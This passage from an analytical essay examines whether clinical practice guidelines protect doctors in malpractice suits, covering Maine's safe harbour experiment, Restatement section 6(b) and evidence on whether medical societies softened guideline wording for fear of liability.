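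Smith's main explanation is that the guidelines covered too little. He estimates that they applied to no more than 1% or 2% of medical cases in the state, though in 1993 he had put the figure at 3% or 4%. A rough calculation supports him. GAO reports that the country's largest malpractice insurer received 13.9 claims for every 100 doctors in 1991. At that rate, 400 doctors would face about 445 claims in eight years. The guidelines would apply to about nine of those claims at 2%, or 18 at 4%. The share was probably higher in the four chosen specialties than in medicine as a whole. But some of the doctors would not have followed the guideline, and most claims never reach a trial, so even a defence that worked perfectly might have appeared in court only a few times.

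Defence lawyers also disliked it. They had warned from the start that nobody could write a guideline broad enough for the profession to accept and narrow enough to fit the facts of a particular lawsuit. They preferred to present the defendant as a thoughtful doctor using his judgement in difficult circumstances, and feared jurors would think less of one who seemed to work from a checklist. They also did not want to be the first to test a new statute in the state's highest court. In 1995 Smith complained that the lawyer and insurer, not the doctor, would decide whether to use the defence. At least one leading insurer had already written to its doctors questioning whether the guidelines would protect them.

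The safe harbour could have ended cases before trial, where a count of trials would miss them. In Maine a malpractice claim first goes to a screening panel, and if the panel unanimously finds against the patient, the jury can hear about it. Lawyers told GAO that they expected guidelines to matter most at this stage, because a patient who lost before the panel might give up. But GAO had found no example by September 1993, and if many patients had given up, the Bureau of Insurance should have seen some change in claims or settlement costs.

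Smith does not consider the project a failure, and he would like another state to try it with more specialties. The evidence from Maine is too limited to show that a broad safe harbour would fail, but it shows that doctors will sign up for legal protection in large numbers even when their lawyers have little interest in using it.

### Other states, and an imaginary safe harbour in Oregon

Several states passed similar laws in the 1990s. Kentucky's was weaker because it only created a presumption that a doctor who followed a guideline had met the standard of care. Florida protected doctors who complied but also let patients use the guidelines as evidence. Minnesota offered a complete defence, and Vermont planned to let courts treat state-approved guidelines as the standard of care.

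Little came of these laws. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) quotes another scholar's finding that Minnesota and Florida appear never to have issued any guidelines and that Vermont seems to have abandoned its project. The Center for Justice & Democracy disagrees about Florida, saying the state began a demonstration project in 1996. According to the medical review *Defensive Medicine*, by 2019 no state had a safe harbour law in force that could test the idea.

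Researchers in Oregon tested a hypothetical rule that would let doctors claim protection for following a guideline. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed closed malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended under such a rule. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favour only 1% of the time, according to *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, a Becker's Hospital Review news report on the study.

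Healthcare Dive, another trade publication, reports the result as three claims out of 970, or about 0.3%. Three claims would be 1% of about 300, so the researchers may have applied the hypothetical rule to only some of the 970 claims, but the effect is tiny either way.

The researchers thought a safe harbour might improve patients' safety more than it reduced doctors' legal bills, since it would give doctors another reason to follow guidelines. That is plausible, but a review of old claims cannot test it, because the doctors had already made their decisions. Nor can it show whether a safe harbour would have led doctors to order fewer unnecessary tests, which was Maine's primary goal.

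A safe harbour could not have improved the result in cases that lawyers had turned down or that doctors had won without one, so the 1% figure does not show that guidelines rarely protect doctors. But the study gives reason to doubt that safe harbours would save doctors and their insurers much money on claims.

### The fairness of a one-sided rule

Doctors' organisations argue that the ordinary system is unfair to them because nobody tells them the legal standard in advance. An expert describes it to a jury years later, when everyone knows the patient came to harm. The American Medical Association estimated that defensive medicine cost $15 billion in 1989 and hoped guidelines would reduce the waste.

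The association also defended one-sided rules as constitutional. According to Mello, it argued that due process does not always require both sides to have the same evidence or presumptions. Yet it opposed a proposal for judges to adopt guidelines automatically as the standard of care, arguing that guidelines were not yet good enough. A patient's lawyer could fairly ask why the same guidelines should then be good enough to clear a doctor.

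Patients' advocates object that a safe harbour can defeat good claims as well as bad ones. If an insurer has written a guideline to save money, a doctor may follow it exactly and still give poor care. The Center for Justice & Democracy adds that the few state experiments provide little support for a national policy.

Mello agreed that Maine's rule was unfair and argued that neither physicians nor patients should be able to use a guideline as independent proof.

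Mello's first argument against letting patients use guidelines as evidence of negligence is that doctors often don't follow them. A review of 23 studies covering 143 sets of guidelines found that doctors followed them only 54.5% of the time on average. Researchers called a chest pain guideline "successfully implemented" when they measured 64% compliance. At one university practice, only 13% of patients had the yearly mammogram that well-known guidelines recommended. If close to half of all doctors depart from a guideline, Mello reasons, it does not describe a custom, and departing from it does not show negligence.

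Mello then considers whether the law should use guidelines to hold doctors to a higher standard, and concludes that this would leave them less certain of their duties. A doctor may find a dozen guidelines on the same problem, some of them very vague. In one on heart bypass surgery, the National Institutes of Health told doctors to avoid "unnecessary and redundant procedures". A doctor who is unsure what the law requires will tend to do too much, because an extra test costs him far less than a lawsuit could. Mello therefore predicts more defensive medicine. Her prediction comes from economic theory, and Maine's experience does not test it, because patients there could not use the guidelines.

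Courts normally admit relevant evidence whichever party offers it, and the few exceptions have strong reasons. In a criminal trial, for example, the defendant may bring evidence of his good character, but the prosecutor may not be the first to bring evidence of his bad character, because jurors might convict him for being a bad person. Mello finds no equally good reason to let only doctors use guidelines, since other industries also face expensive lawsuits and legislators can limit doctors' liability more directly.

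Supporters of Maine's law also hoped to end the "battle of the experts", in which each side pays a doctor to contradict the other side's doctor. Mello replies that someone still has to explain whether the guideline fits the patient. In Hyams's survey of malpractice lawyers, only 4.7% said that a guideline had reduced the need for an expert, and about 12% said it had increased it.

She concludes that courts should use guidelines only as supporting evidence. An expert could describe what doctors customarily do and then mention that a respected society recommends the same thing.

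Mello's argument about evidence is persuasive against Maine's law, which kept relevant information from the jury. Her argument about the gap between guidelines and practice is weaker than it looks, because it applies mainly to patients who use guidelines as evidence against doctors. If a guideline requires more than most doctors do, a doctor who follows it has done more than the legal minimum, and the jury has good reason to count that in his favour.

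The exception is a guideline that recommends doing less than doctors usually do, such as the one on neck X-rays. A court that judges doctors by custom could find a doctor negligent for following it. Doctors also most need protection when they follow guidelines of this kind, because the guidelines are meant to stop them from ordering tests out of fear of being sued.

### Section 6(b)

The American Law Institute addressed the problem in section 6(b) of its malpractice Restatement, which allows evidence that a doctor complied with "a relevant and authoritative practice guideline" to rebut the patient's claim that he breached the standard of care. This evidence can also be enough for a jury to find that he met an acceptable alternative standard. Compliance can therefore be prima facie evidence of adequate care, but the jury can still find against him.

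A patient can use a guideline to support her own expert or to challenge the doctor's. But the official commentary says she cannot prove negligence with a guideline alone.

| Rule | If the doctor followed the guideline | If the doctor departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Most states | Some evidence of adequate care | Some evidence of negligence |
| Maine's project | Complete defence for doctors who had joined | Patient may not raise it |
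| Mello's proposal | Experts may cite it to support their view of custom | Experts may cite it to support their view of custom |
| Section 6(b) | Can be enough for a jury to clear the doctor | Patient also needs an expert |

Hall, one of the three law professors who drafted the Restatement, explains the rule with an example adapted from its commentary. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, recommends that women with no sign of raised risk have a mammogram every two years. A doctor discusses the pros and cons with a low-risk patient and tells her she does not need one every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns she has stage 3 breast cancer.

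The patient sues, and her expert testifies that yearly screening is better and would have caught the cancer earlier. The doctor has no expert on the standard of care, only the Task Force's recommendation. Under section 6(b), the recommendation is enough to get him to a jury, so the judge cannot decide the issue against him just because he has no expert.

Hall then reverses the positions. This time the patient has no expert but has a recommendation from the American Cancer Society for yearly mammograms, which she gets into evidence while cross-examining the doctor. She loses before the case goes to the jury, because showing that some authorities would have screened her sooner does not prove that a competent doctor had to.

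### Why one guideline can clear a doctor but not convict him

Hall defends this difference with the same logic that makes guidelines more useful to doctors than to patients under England's *Bolam* rule. A doctor is negligent only if he failed to meet every acceptable standard. Proof that he met one therefore shows he was not negligent, but proof that he missed one is not enough to show negligence, because he may have met another.

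Suppose a guideline recommends yearly mammograms for low-risk women, but screening every two years is also acceptable. Dr Adams screens his patients every two years, and Dr Brown waits five. Both depart from the guideline, but only Brown is negligent. Jurors who know only that a doctor did not screen every year cannot tell whether he was negligent. If they also know that he screened every two years, they can tell that he was not.

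A patient's lawyer could have asked the American Medical Association why a guideline should count for the physician but not against. The guideline is no more reliable when the physician uses it, but the physician has less to prove with it than the patient does.

Hall points out that courts already treat prescription drug labels in much the same way. If a doctor prescribes a drug as its federally approved label directs, that is prima facie evidence that he acted properly. A patient who shows only that the doctor departed from the label has not proved negligence, because doctors often have good reasons to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

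The logic assumes that the guideline describes acceptable care and that there is more than one acceptable approach, neither of which is always true. Following a bad guideline does not show that a doctor's care was acceptable. David Eddy, a pioneer of the guidelines movement whom Mello discusses, reserved the word "standard" for practices with well-understood results that virtually all patients would want. He thought exceptions should be rare and a departure "should trigger thoughts of malpractice". If only one approach is acceptable, a doctor who departs from it is negligent, and a guideline that clearly identified it as the only one would be as informative when the patient offered it as evidence as when the doctor did.

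Section 6(b) makes no exception for such guidelines, so the patient must still pay an expert to say that there was no acceptable alternative. This may be a small burden if she needs an expert anyway, for instance to prove that the mistake caused her injury. But some patients could lose an advantage they have now. Any court that still presumes, without expert testimony, that a patient's guideline sets the standard would have to stop doing so if it adopted the Institute's rule.

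### Stewart and Peck against Hall

Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two prominent lawyers for injured patients, took part in the Institute's discussions of the Restatement and now want courts to reject section 6(b). They call it a "safe harbor" for doctors that patients cannot use in the same way. They also argue that the section would turn hearsay into proof and let doctors escape liability by citing a document whose authors nobody can cross-examine.

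Hall replies that the section does not change the rules of evidence. A lawyer still has to get the guideline admitted, usually with an expert's help. The section applies only after that, when the judge decides whether the guideline is enough to support a finding for the doctor. The patient can call her own expert to attack the guideline. Hall's argument is stronger here, because a rule that lets the jury reject a guideline is very different from the complete defence that Maine offered. Stewart and Peck are right that nobody can question the committee that wrote the guideline, but the same is true of every medical text that courts admit as a learned treatise.

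Their criticism of the guidelines themselves is harder to dismiss. They describe a field full of contradictory recommendations and conflicts of interest, and cite an estimate that up to half of all guidelines are untrustworthy. Hall points out that this figure comes from surgeons in Barcelona and depends on how one measures trustworthiness. He also reprints two of his opponents' passages with "experts" in place of "guidelines" to show that the same complaints apply to the witnesses whom lawyers choose and pay. He argues that an authoritative guideline at least reflects the views of many doctors and a review of the research, whereas an expert may have little more than his own experience.

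The comparison is fair for the best guidelines, but judges have to identify them. Section 6(b) covers only "authoritative" guidelines, and the commentary says that the judge should decide which ones qualify. Judges can do this, as when a federal appeals court in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* refused to defer to guidelines that it thought organizations had written to protect their members in court. Most weak guidelines will have less obvious faults, and the drafters say that courts will need to develop the test case by case.

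These disputes stem from a disagreement about who should set the standard. Stewart and Peck want the principle of *The T.J. Hooper* to apply to doctors as it does to tug owners. Hall relies on malpractice law's traditional deference to the profession, which is the law in most states. Whether the law should defer this much is a separate question, which the logic of section 6(b) does not settle.

The rule may also matter less than either side's tone suggests. Its drafters cite the trial of Daniel Merenstein, a young doctor who followed national guidelines on prostate screening, as a reason doctors need courts to recognise guidelines. But section 6(b) would have done little for his side, because it guarantees no more than experts and a jury trial, and his side already had both. At most, the judge might have told the jurors that they could find for the defence on the guidelines alone, and they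 could still have declined to.

Section 6(b) does not guarantee that a guideline will protect a doctor from liability or that patients cannot use it against him. A surgeon could easily believe both after reading *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article for ear, nose and throat surgeons. It says that the new standard "recognizes adherence to guidelines as a defense" and that guidelines are "not a double-edged sword".

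### Will courts adopt it?

Hall cites no court that has adopted or refused section 6(b), and as of February 2026 the Institute had not released the final text. Few earlier cases support the rule. Hall relies most on *Arpin v. United States* (2008), in which a patient's expert testified that a supervising doctor must always personally examine a patient whom a trainee has already seen. Judge Richard Posner rejected that view, partly because Medicare's payment rules did not require it and the patient had not shown that the standard was higher than those rules.

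This is weak support, because Medicare's rules determine what the government will pay for, and no medical society wrote them as advice on care. The court also upheld the finding of negligence on another ground, so the patient won. Stewart and Peck therefore dismiss the court's discussion as a passing comment, while Hall regards it as a holding that the patient's first theory failed as a matter of law.

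A New York case about a doctor's licence may be a sign of resistance. In *Yi v. New York State Board for Professional Medical Conduct* (2024), an appeal court said that guidelines "do not define a standard of care as to medical negligence", though it still took notice of the guidelines before it. The state's highest court affirmed the decision in May 2025. Section 6(b) does not require a guideline to define the standard, so a New York court could adopt the rule without contradicting *Yi*, but a judge who disliked the rule could quote *Yi* against it.

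Stewart and Peck recall that courts "roundly rejected" the core of the Institute's new rules on defective product design in the decade after it approved them. Patients' lawyers hope courts will also reject section 6(b), and one of their leaders has called for "forceful resistance" to it.

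## Did medical bodies soften their guidelines for fear of liability?

Some medical societies probably softened their guidelines for fear of liability, but nobody has shown how often. Softening means rewording a standard so that it demands less or leaves more to discretion, for example by changing "should" to "may consider". Societies had a financial reason to do this on their members' behalf, and in 2004 a medical magazine suggested that it was happening. But most of the recommendations researchers have counted still use "should", and societies also had reasons unrelated to lawsuits for writing loosely.

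### When a firm rule costs members money

A committee of specialists writing a recommendation about a drug might say that doctors "should" give it within an hour of the diagnosis, or that they "may consider" doing so. If a doctor waits three hours and the patient sues, "should" is much worse for him, because the patient's lawyer can read the jury a plain instruction that he did not follow. "Should" is better for him if he gave the drug in time, because his own lawyer can then read the instruction to the jury.

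Whether members as a group gain or lose from firm wording depends on how often they would follow the rule. Let d be the share of cases in which they depart from it. Let A be the amount by which firm wording raises the chance that a doctor who departed has to pay an injured patient, and B the amount by which it lowers that chance for a doctor who complied. Assume for now that patients are equally likely to be harmed either way. For each injured patient, firm wording then adds dA to the expected number of payments and removes (1 − d)B. It costs members more than it saves them when dA > (1 − d)B, or equivalently when d > B/(A + B).

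Suppose A is 0.15 and B is 0.05, so that a departure hurts a doctor three times as much as compliance helps him. The threshold is then 0.05/0.20, or 25%. For 1,000 injured patients, the results look like this:

| Share of cases in which doctors depart | Extra payments after departures | Payments avoided after compliance | Net effect of firm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 45 | 30 fewer payments |
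| 25% | 37.5 | 37.5 | No change |
| 40% | 60 | 30 | 30 more payments |

These values of A and B are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. There are better figures for d, the rate at which doctors depart from guidelines. In the figures Mello collected, d averages about 45%, and it was 36% even for the chest pain guideline that researchers called a success. With these values of A and B, a committee that cared only about payments would choose soft wording at either rate.

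That committee would be ignoring the injuries a firm rule prevents. Suppose that under soft wording doctors pay 200 of 1,000 injured patients, and that firm wording raises the figure to 230 if doctors depart from the rule 40% of the time. If firm wording also prevents 15% of the injuries, only 850 patients are harmed, and at the same rate doctors pay about 196 of them. Firm wording saves the members money if it prevents more than about 13% of the injuries, even if they still depart from the rule 40% of the time.

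The wording also affects d. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a paper on methods, reports a study in which Dutch family doctors followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. If clarity caused the whole difference, a committee that saw how doctors responded to a vague rule would expect d to be 65%, but d for a firm rule would be 33%. Clarity may not be the whole cause, since simple treatments are easier both to describe clearly and to carry out. But the paper also cites an experiment with written cases of back pain, in which specific guidelines led to more appropriate test orders and fewer inappropriate ones than vague guidelines did.

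The model has other gaps. It treats every payment as the same size and leaves out the cost of defending a suit that the doctor wins. It also assumes that firm wording matters in court, which it may not if the patient's expert would have described the same standard without it. Finally, it pools the members' gains and losses, although firm wording helps careful members and hurts less careful ones. If the less careful members are numerous or vocal, a society might soften a rule that would save its members money overall.

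The people who wrote guidelines had little reason to fear being sued themselves. In 1992 a National Academies committee knew of no patient who had sued a guideline's developers for negligent standard-setting. If fear of liability shaped the wording, it was mostly fear that the medical bodies' members would be sued.

### What the societies said about their motives

The earliest broad evidence comes from *Practice Guidelines* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO, of how specialty societies developed guidelines. It found that societies usually wrote them to improve care or to defend themselves against forces outside their specialty. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidelines for Clinical Practice* (1992), which reports that 27 societies responded, says the second reason could include reducing malpractice and its costs, making insurers more consistent about what they paid for, or answering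 a rival specialty's guideline.

So concern about malpractice suits motivated at least some societies, but that doesn't show whether it made their guidelines vaguer or stricter. A society that wants fewer lawsuits can write a vague rule that is hard to use in court, or a strict one that prevents injuries, as the anaesthetists did.

The rest of the auditors' findings give only slight support to the idea that medical societies generally softened their guidelines. The auditors reported that guidelines usually recommended a specific action for a given clinical situation. Societies also disagreed about whether to use legal disclaimers. If they had all been equally worried about lawsuits, they would probably have agreed more about such an easy precaution. The auditors made no recommendations, partly because nobody had evaluated the effects of guidelines.

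Some medical societies were worried about liability. At a 1987 meeting of the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, societies that had guidelines and societies without them debated the risks of setting standards. In 1990 the American Medical Association published a long paper on the legal implications. According to the Institute of Medicine, the paper reassured some groups that they would not invite legal trouble if they followed objective procedures, kept to scientific and medical considerations, and took care in writing and updating their recommendations.

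These groups worried about publishing guidelines at all, which is different from worrying about the word "should". A society that was frightened enough would publish nothing, leaving no text for researchers who study the wording of guidelines. Those researchers could therefore underestimate the effect of liability even if they measured every verb correctly.

James Todd, the association's executive vice president, gave a medical reason at the time for preferring the word "parameters", though the choice is often taken as a sign of legal caution. *The Defensive Effect of Medical Practice Policies in Malpractice Litigation* (Hall, 1991) quotes him as saying that a parameter "builds a fence around a subject with a lot of room inside". Todd said doctors need that room because patients, resources and diseases vary. He may also have had lawsuits in mind, since he complained elsewhere that in court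 anybody could say the standard was whatever he thought it ought to be. However, that complaint is a reason to put a standard in writing and doesn't explain why anyone would make it vague.

In a 1989 news report that Hall quotes, John Gartland of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons said that many practitioners wanted standards "so watered down that they're meaningless", and that "The more specific [standards] are, the more our guys scream". This is good evidence of pressure from members, because Gartland was describing his own colleagues and had no obvious reason to make them look bad. He did not say why they objected. They may have feared being sued, or may just have disliked being told how to operate.

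The most direct claim about lawsuits appeared in 2004 in *Medical Economics*, a business magazine for doctors. The medical blog KevinMD quotes the passage. The magazine suggests that when guideline writers see a patient's lawyer win by proving that a doctor did not follow one of their guidelines, "they may simply weaken the guideline". It says earlier guidelines might have told the doctor what he "should do", while newer ones, written more defensively, tell him what he "might consider doing".

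The mechanism is plausible, but the passage is weak evidence for it. It names no guideline that changed and no lawsuit that caused a change, and the two wordings are invented examples. Part of the article reports complaints from patients' lawyers that the obstetricians' college was writing guidelines to shield doctors. Those lawyers may have been right, but they had an interest in complaining about soft guidelines because firm ones help them win cases.

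A society writing about its own guideline is a better source. *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society (ECAS) on Catheter Ablation*, by Cappato, Levy and colleagues (2025), covers a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat. They write that doctors increasingly see guidelines as "creating unjustified legal liability for practitioners". They object that recommendations have become close to orders, and want "recommendation" to regain its older meaning of presenting something favourably. They also want courts to stop using guidelines to settle medical disputes.

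This shows a medical body considering liability when deciding how much a recommendation should demand. But the same pages give another reason, which is that few trials are good enough to support a firm recommendation. The society's main remedy is to make fewer recommendations, keeping only those with solid evidence, rather than to weaken each one. A doctor who ignored one of the remaining recommendations might face more legal risk than before, since he could no longer argue that the guideline was full of guesswork.

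### Disclaimers

Many guidelines come with a statement that they do not bind anyone. In its 1990 paper, the American Medical Association offered societies a model statement that following the parameters was voluntary, that they should not be considered "inclusive of all proper methods of care", and that the doctor must make the final judgement in light of the patient's circumstances. The Association for Molecular Pathology, whose members run genetic and other laboratory tests, now uses almost the same words in a disclaimer in *Catching Up to Increased Complexity in Breast Cancer Molecular Testing*. It adds that its guidelines do not "establish a standard of care".

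The German Society of Neurology goes further in *Guidelines for diagnosis and treatment in neurology*, its guideline on a form of Lyme disease that affects the nervous system. The guideline includes a notice that departing from a guideline does not create liability and following one does not remove it. In the model's terms, the society declares that A and B are both zero, though German courts do not have to agree.

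Disclaimers are the clearest sign in the guidelines that medical societies think about courts. A sentence about the legal standard of care does not help a doctor decide how to treat a patient, so the society must have written it for someone else. But a disclaimer does not show that the society also softened its recommendations. A society might add one so that it can safely leave "should" in the text. If so, societies use disclaimers instead of softer verbs, and the guidelines with the longest disclaimers could have the firmest recommendations.

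Hall argued in 1991 that disclaimers were a mistake even from the doctors' point of view. His example was a guideline on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. It sorted patients into those who should usually have the test, those who usually should not, and those about whom doctors disagreed. Hall thought this was precise enough to protect a doctor who followed it. But the guideline also included a general warning that family circumstances, work and personal preferences might matter. Hall predicted that patients' lawyers would use this warning to argue that the doctor should have departed from the guideline.

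Hall argues that doctors cannot have both wide discretion and freedom from scrutiny. If a guideline leaves everything to the doctor's judgement, the jury will hear experts argue about whether that judgement was good, as it would without a guideline. A disclaimer that halved both A and B in the model would not change the 25% threshold. It would halve both what members lose from a firm rule when they mostly ignore it and what they gain when they mostly follow it.

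A dispute over Lyme disease shows that medical societies do not always disclaim as much as they could. *Proposed Lyme Disease Guidelines and Psychiatric Illnesses*, a critique of a guideline that the Infectious Diseases Society of America and others were preparing, found that its disclaimer was longer than those in the society's other guidelines. The disclaimer acknowledged individual variation, said compliance was voluntary and protected the authors from claims for losses, but it did not warn against using the guideline as a legal standard of care. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had included such a warning with its own criteria for counting Lyme cases.

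The critics thought the omission suited the society because, they said, its members had often testified against doctors who treated Lyme disease differently. The accusation comes from opponents, but it fits the model. When nearly all of a society's members follow its guideline, d is low for them, and they have little to fear from a court that takes the guideline seriously. The risk falls on doctors outside the society's consensus, who had no say in the wording.

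### How often do guidelines say "should"?

Researchers who analysed the American Urological Association's guidelines did not find that the later ones were full of soft verbs. They would be expected to be if lawsuits had pushed societies from "should" to "might consider". The study, which Physician's Weekly summarises, covered 18 documents with 754 recommendations. *Flying blind?* provides a rough European comparison. It classified recommendations on monitoring ten common chronic diseases in guidelines from German medical societies and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

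| Guidelines | Recommendations | "Must" | "Should" or "ought to" | "May" or "consider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American urologists | 754 | 1.5% | 73.9% | 17.6% |
| NICE | 103 | 0% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| German societies | 60 | 0% | 90.0% | 8.3% |

The remaining 7% of the urologists' recommendations had no verb of this kind, and one German recommendation was too ambiguous to classify.

American urologists wrote "should" about four times as often as "may". They used soft verbs somewhat more than the Europeans did, as one would expect if American lawsuits made a difference. But treating urology patients differs from monitoring chronic diseases, and that could easily explain a gap of four to nine percentage points. Each count also covers only one period, so it can't show whether the wording softened over time. If 90% of urology recommendations had used "should" in 1990, for example, these counts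 would miss a real softening to 74%.

"Must" is rare in guidelines generally. *More Guidelines than states*, a study of American guidance on testing for lead poisoning, found so few instances that it grouped them with "should". *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation* found that British veterinary guidelines on antibiotics for cattle and sheep also use "should" most, and often keep "must" for mandatory instructions, such as using the most critically important antibiotics only as a last resort. Vets presumably worry less about ruinous lawsuits than American surgeons do, so a missing "must" is not good evidence of legal fear.

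The veterinary study also cites research showing that "must" conveys the strongest obligation and that readers vary least in how they understand it. They differ more over how far "should" binds them. In *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, strong recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often people said they would treat, but intentions varied widely when recommendations were weak.

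The urology study found another problem, which is that the verb did not show how strong a recommendation was. The association sorts its statements into five kinds:

| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | 135 | 17.9% |
| Moderate recommendation | 187 | 24.8% |
| Conditional recommendation | 83 | 11.0% |
| Clinical principle | 156 | 20.7% |
| Expert opinion | 193 | 25.6% |

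Both "should" and "may" appeared in all five types of statement. The percentages imply about 557 uses of "should". There were only 478 strong recommendations, moderate recommendations and clinical principles combined, so at least 79 conditional recommendations or expert opinions must also have used the word.

The European figures are similar. Among NICE recommendations for which the researchers found no direct evidence, 39 said "should" and 10 said "consider", which is close to the proportion for NICE recommendations as a whole. (The study gives the total without direct evidence, German and English together, as 80, while its separate counts add up to 85.)

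Guideline writers who mainly feared lawsuits would not use such firm wording on weak evidence, because it exposes members to liability for ignoring what may be no more than a committee's opinion. If fear of liability were softening guidelines, we would expect to find weak verbs where the evidence is strong. Some of the urologists' strong recommendations do use "may", and a researcher looking for softening should start with those. Not all of them will be soft, because "may" can also give permission. For example, a statement that doctors may safely omit a test protects a doctor who omits it.

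### One guideline before and after

A single edition of a guideline cannot show that it was softened. The right evidence would be two editions, one from before a lawsuit or a change in the law and one from after, with no new research to explain the difference. The *Medical Economics* passage describes such a change in general terms but gives no example.

Obstetrics provides a real but confusing example of a revision. Obstetricians use tracings of a baby's heart rate during labour to decide whether the baby is in trouble. Dickens and Cook (2010) describe new monitoring guidelines in which the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists added an "intermediate" category between reassuring and nonreassuring tracings. The new category gives doctors more room for judgement. If a doctor waits after an intermediate tracing and the baby is injured, the doctor's lawyer can argue that the tracing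 did not call for immediate surgery.

The stated purpose of the change was to reduce unnecessary caesareans, but it is unclear whether fear of liability would have favoured the same change. Avraham (2011), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, quotes another scholar as observing that patients often sue when a vaginal delivery goes wrong but rarely after a caesarean. A committee that wanted only to keep its members out of court might therefore have encouraged them to operate. But it might also have wanted to protect members who waited, which the new category would do. The revision alone therefore doesn't show whether fear of liability influenced the committee.

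The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, which regulates British vets, made its code of conduct firmer by replacing "should" with "must". It described this as the key change needed to make vets' duties clearer. The example is little evidence of what membership societies do, because a regulator has less reason to worry about its readers' legal bills. It does show that people who write professional rules know that the choice of a single verb can matter a great deal.

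### Other reasons to write loosely

Medical evidence is often poor, and when it is, an honest committee will write a loose guideline whatever the courts do. John Ball, who ran the American College of Physicians, said in 1989, "If the data [are] really firm, the guidelines should be strict," and that weaker data called for looser guidelines. Some societies have made this a formal rule. *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma*, a plan for a future guideline, follows the rules of the American Physical Therapy Association. The guideline will use "must" only if the evidence is strong and ignoring the advice might cause harm, "should" if the evidence is strong or moderate, and "may" or "could" if it is weak.

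Under such a system, a change from "should" to "may" could mean that the committee had started to grade its evidence honestly. Grading spread during the same decades as the lawsuits, so a simple count of verbs over time would mix the two effects. But grading does not explain everything. The urology and NICE figures show that many committees choose their verbs without paying close attention to the evidence, so other influences could also affect the wording.

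One of these is doctors' attachment to their own judgement. Todd told an interviewer that doctors could not be restricted to one procedure for a given condition because no two patients were exactly alike. Hall called this the "snowflake" theory. He accepted that much of medicine is too varied for detailed rules, but thought that committees should base the strictness of their guidelines on the science rather than assume that they had to preserve doctors' discretion at all costs.

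An episode from the 1970s suggests how strong this attachment was. In 1972 Congress set up local organisations of doctors to review the care of Medicare patients. The law protected doctors from liability for following the organisations' norms, and Congress made clear that it did not intend a presumption of liability against doctors who departed from them. On paper, B was large and A was close to zero. When A is zero, the model's threshold is 100%, so firm norms can only help doctors in court.

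The American Medical Association nevertheless asked Congress to repeal the protection. It told a hearing that the provision could result in "pressuring practitioners to adhere to norms". Doctors who cared mainly about lawsuits would have welcomed that pressure, because following the norms protected them. The association evidently cared more about keeping its members free from the norms than about shielding them from lawsuits.

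The episode is an imperfect test because the association was fighting the whole review programme, in court and in Congress, and might have opposed any part of it. The protection may also have been of little use. The law required doctors to exercise "due care" while following a norm, which some commentators read as bringing back the ordinary rules of negligence, and no defendant seems ever to have used the protection. Still, doctors in Maine signed up in large numbers for a similar scheme twenty years later, when their own specialties had chosen the guidelines. The comparison suggests that doctors cared at least as much about who wrote the rules as about their legal effect.

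Medical societies also have to keep their members. In *Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards Governing Physician Liability*, Havighurst (1991) expected professional bodies to be reluctant to rule out any practice that an appreciable number of members supported. He therefore predicted that their guidelines would set a wide range of acceptable care, except where the science was very clear. If a third of a society's surgeons still use an older technique, writing that surgeons "should use the newer one" would imply that those members are practising badly. The committee therefore has a good reason to write "may use either" even if nobody sues.

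The Michigan State Medical Society's *Specialty Society Clinical Care Guidelines* (1990) is a policy against endorsing anything that prescribes standards of practice, or that someone might interpret as prescribing them, unless the American Medical Association, its component societies or a recognised specialty body has already endorsed it. The phrase about interpretation sounds like a lawyer's, but the policy gives no legal reason. Its main point is that doctors, not government agencies, should develop the standards.

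Insurers gave medical societies another reason to keep the range of accepted treatments wide. Havighurst thought that if an authoritative guideline accepted a range of treatments, an insurer would probably find it legally difficult to refuse payment for any of them. For example, a doctor who scans a patient every year gets paid for every scan if the guideline allows one every one to three years, but the insurer can refuse two out of three if the guideline says every three years. Avraham charges more broadly that medical associations' conflicts of interest with every player in the health industry distort their guidelines.

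A committee that feared lawsuits would probably soften different parts of a guideline than one that feared insurers. Patients often sue over something the doctor failed to do, so a committee worried about lawsuits would soften its instructions to act. It would have no reason to soften its advice against unnecessary tests, because firm advice protects a doctor who skips one. Insurers refuse to pay for things the doctor did, so a committee worried about insurers would soften the advice against tests.

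One early guideline fits the second pattern. The American College of Physicians advised against routine chest X-rays on admission to hospital, unless signs of chest disease "in the judgment of the physician" called for one. Hall pointed out that this exception deprived doctors of a clear defence if they did not order the X-ray. A committee thinking carefully about lawsuits would have left out the exception, so the college may have kept it to preserve doctors' freedom to order X-rays and to charge for them. However, the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield had commissioned the guideline, so the college was not simply resisting insurers, and the exception may just be sensible medicine.

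### How to isolate the effect of liability

No published study appears to separate fear of liability from these other causes, and the studies of verbs did not set out to. Researchers could do it by collecting successive editions of the same guidelines and finding the recommendations that patients' lawyers had used successfully between editions. They would match each with a recommendation from the same guideline that had similar evidence behind it but had not come up in court. Raters who did not know which recommendations had been used in court would then score the firmness of both in the earlier and later editions. If the recommendations used in court softened more than their matches, fear of liability would be the most likely reason.

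Researchers would struggle to find enough recommendations that had figured in a courtroom defeat for the defence. Suppose that 20% of recommendations soften between editions anyway, and that such a defeat raises the figure to 30%. Researchers would need about 290 recommendations with a defeat and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Guidelines played a part in only 17 of the 259 insurance files that Hyams and his colleagues read. At that rate, researchers would have to read some 4,400 files to find 290 defeated recommendations, even if every file that used a guideline involved a different recommendation and the patient's side won every time.

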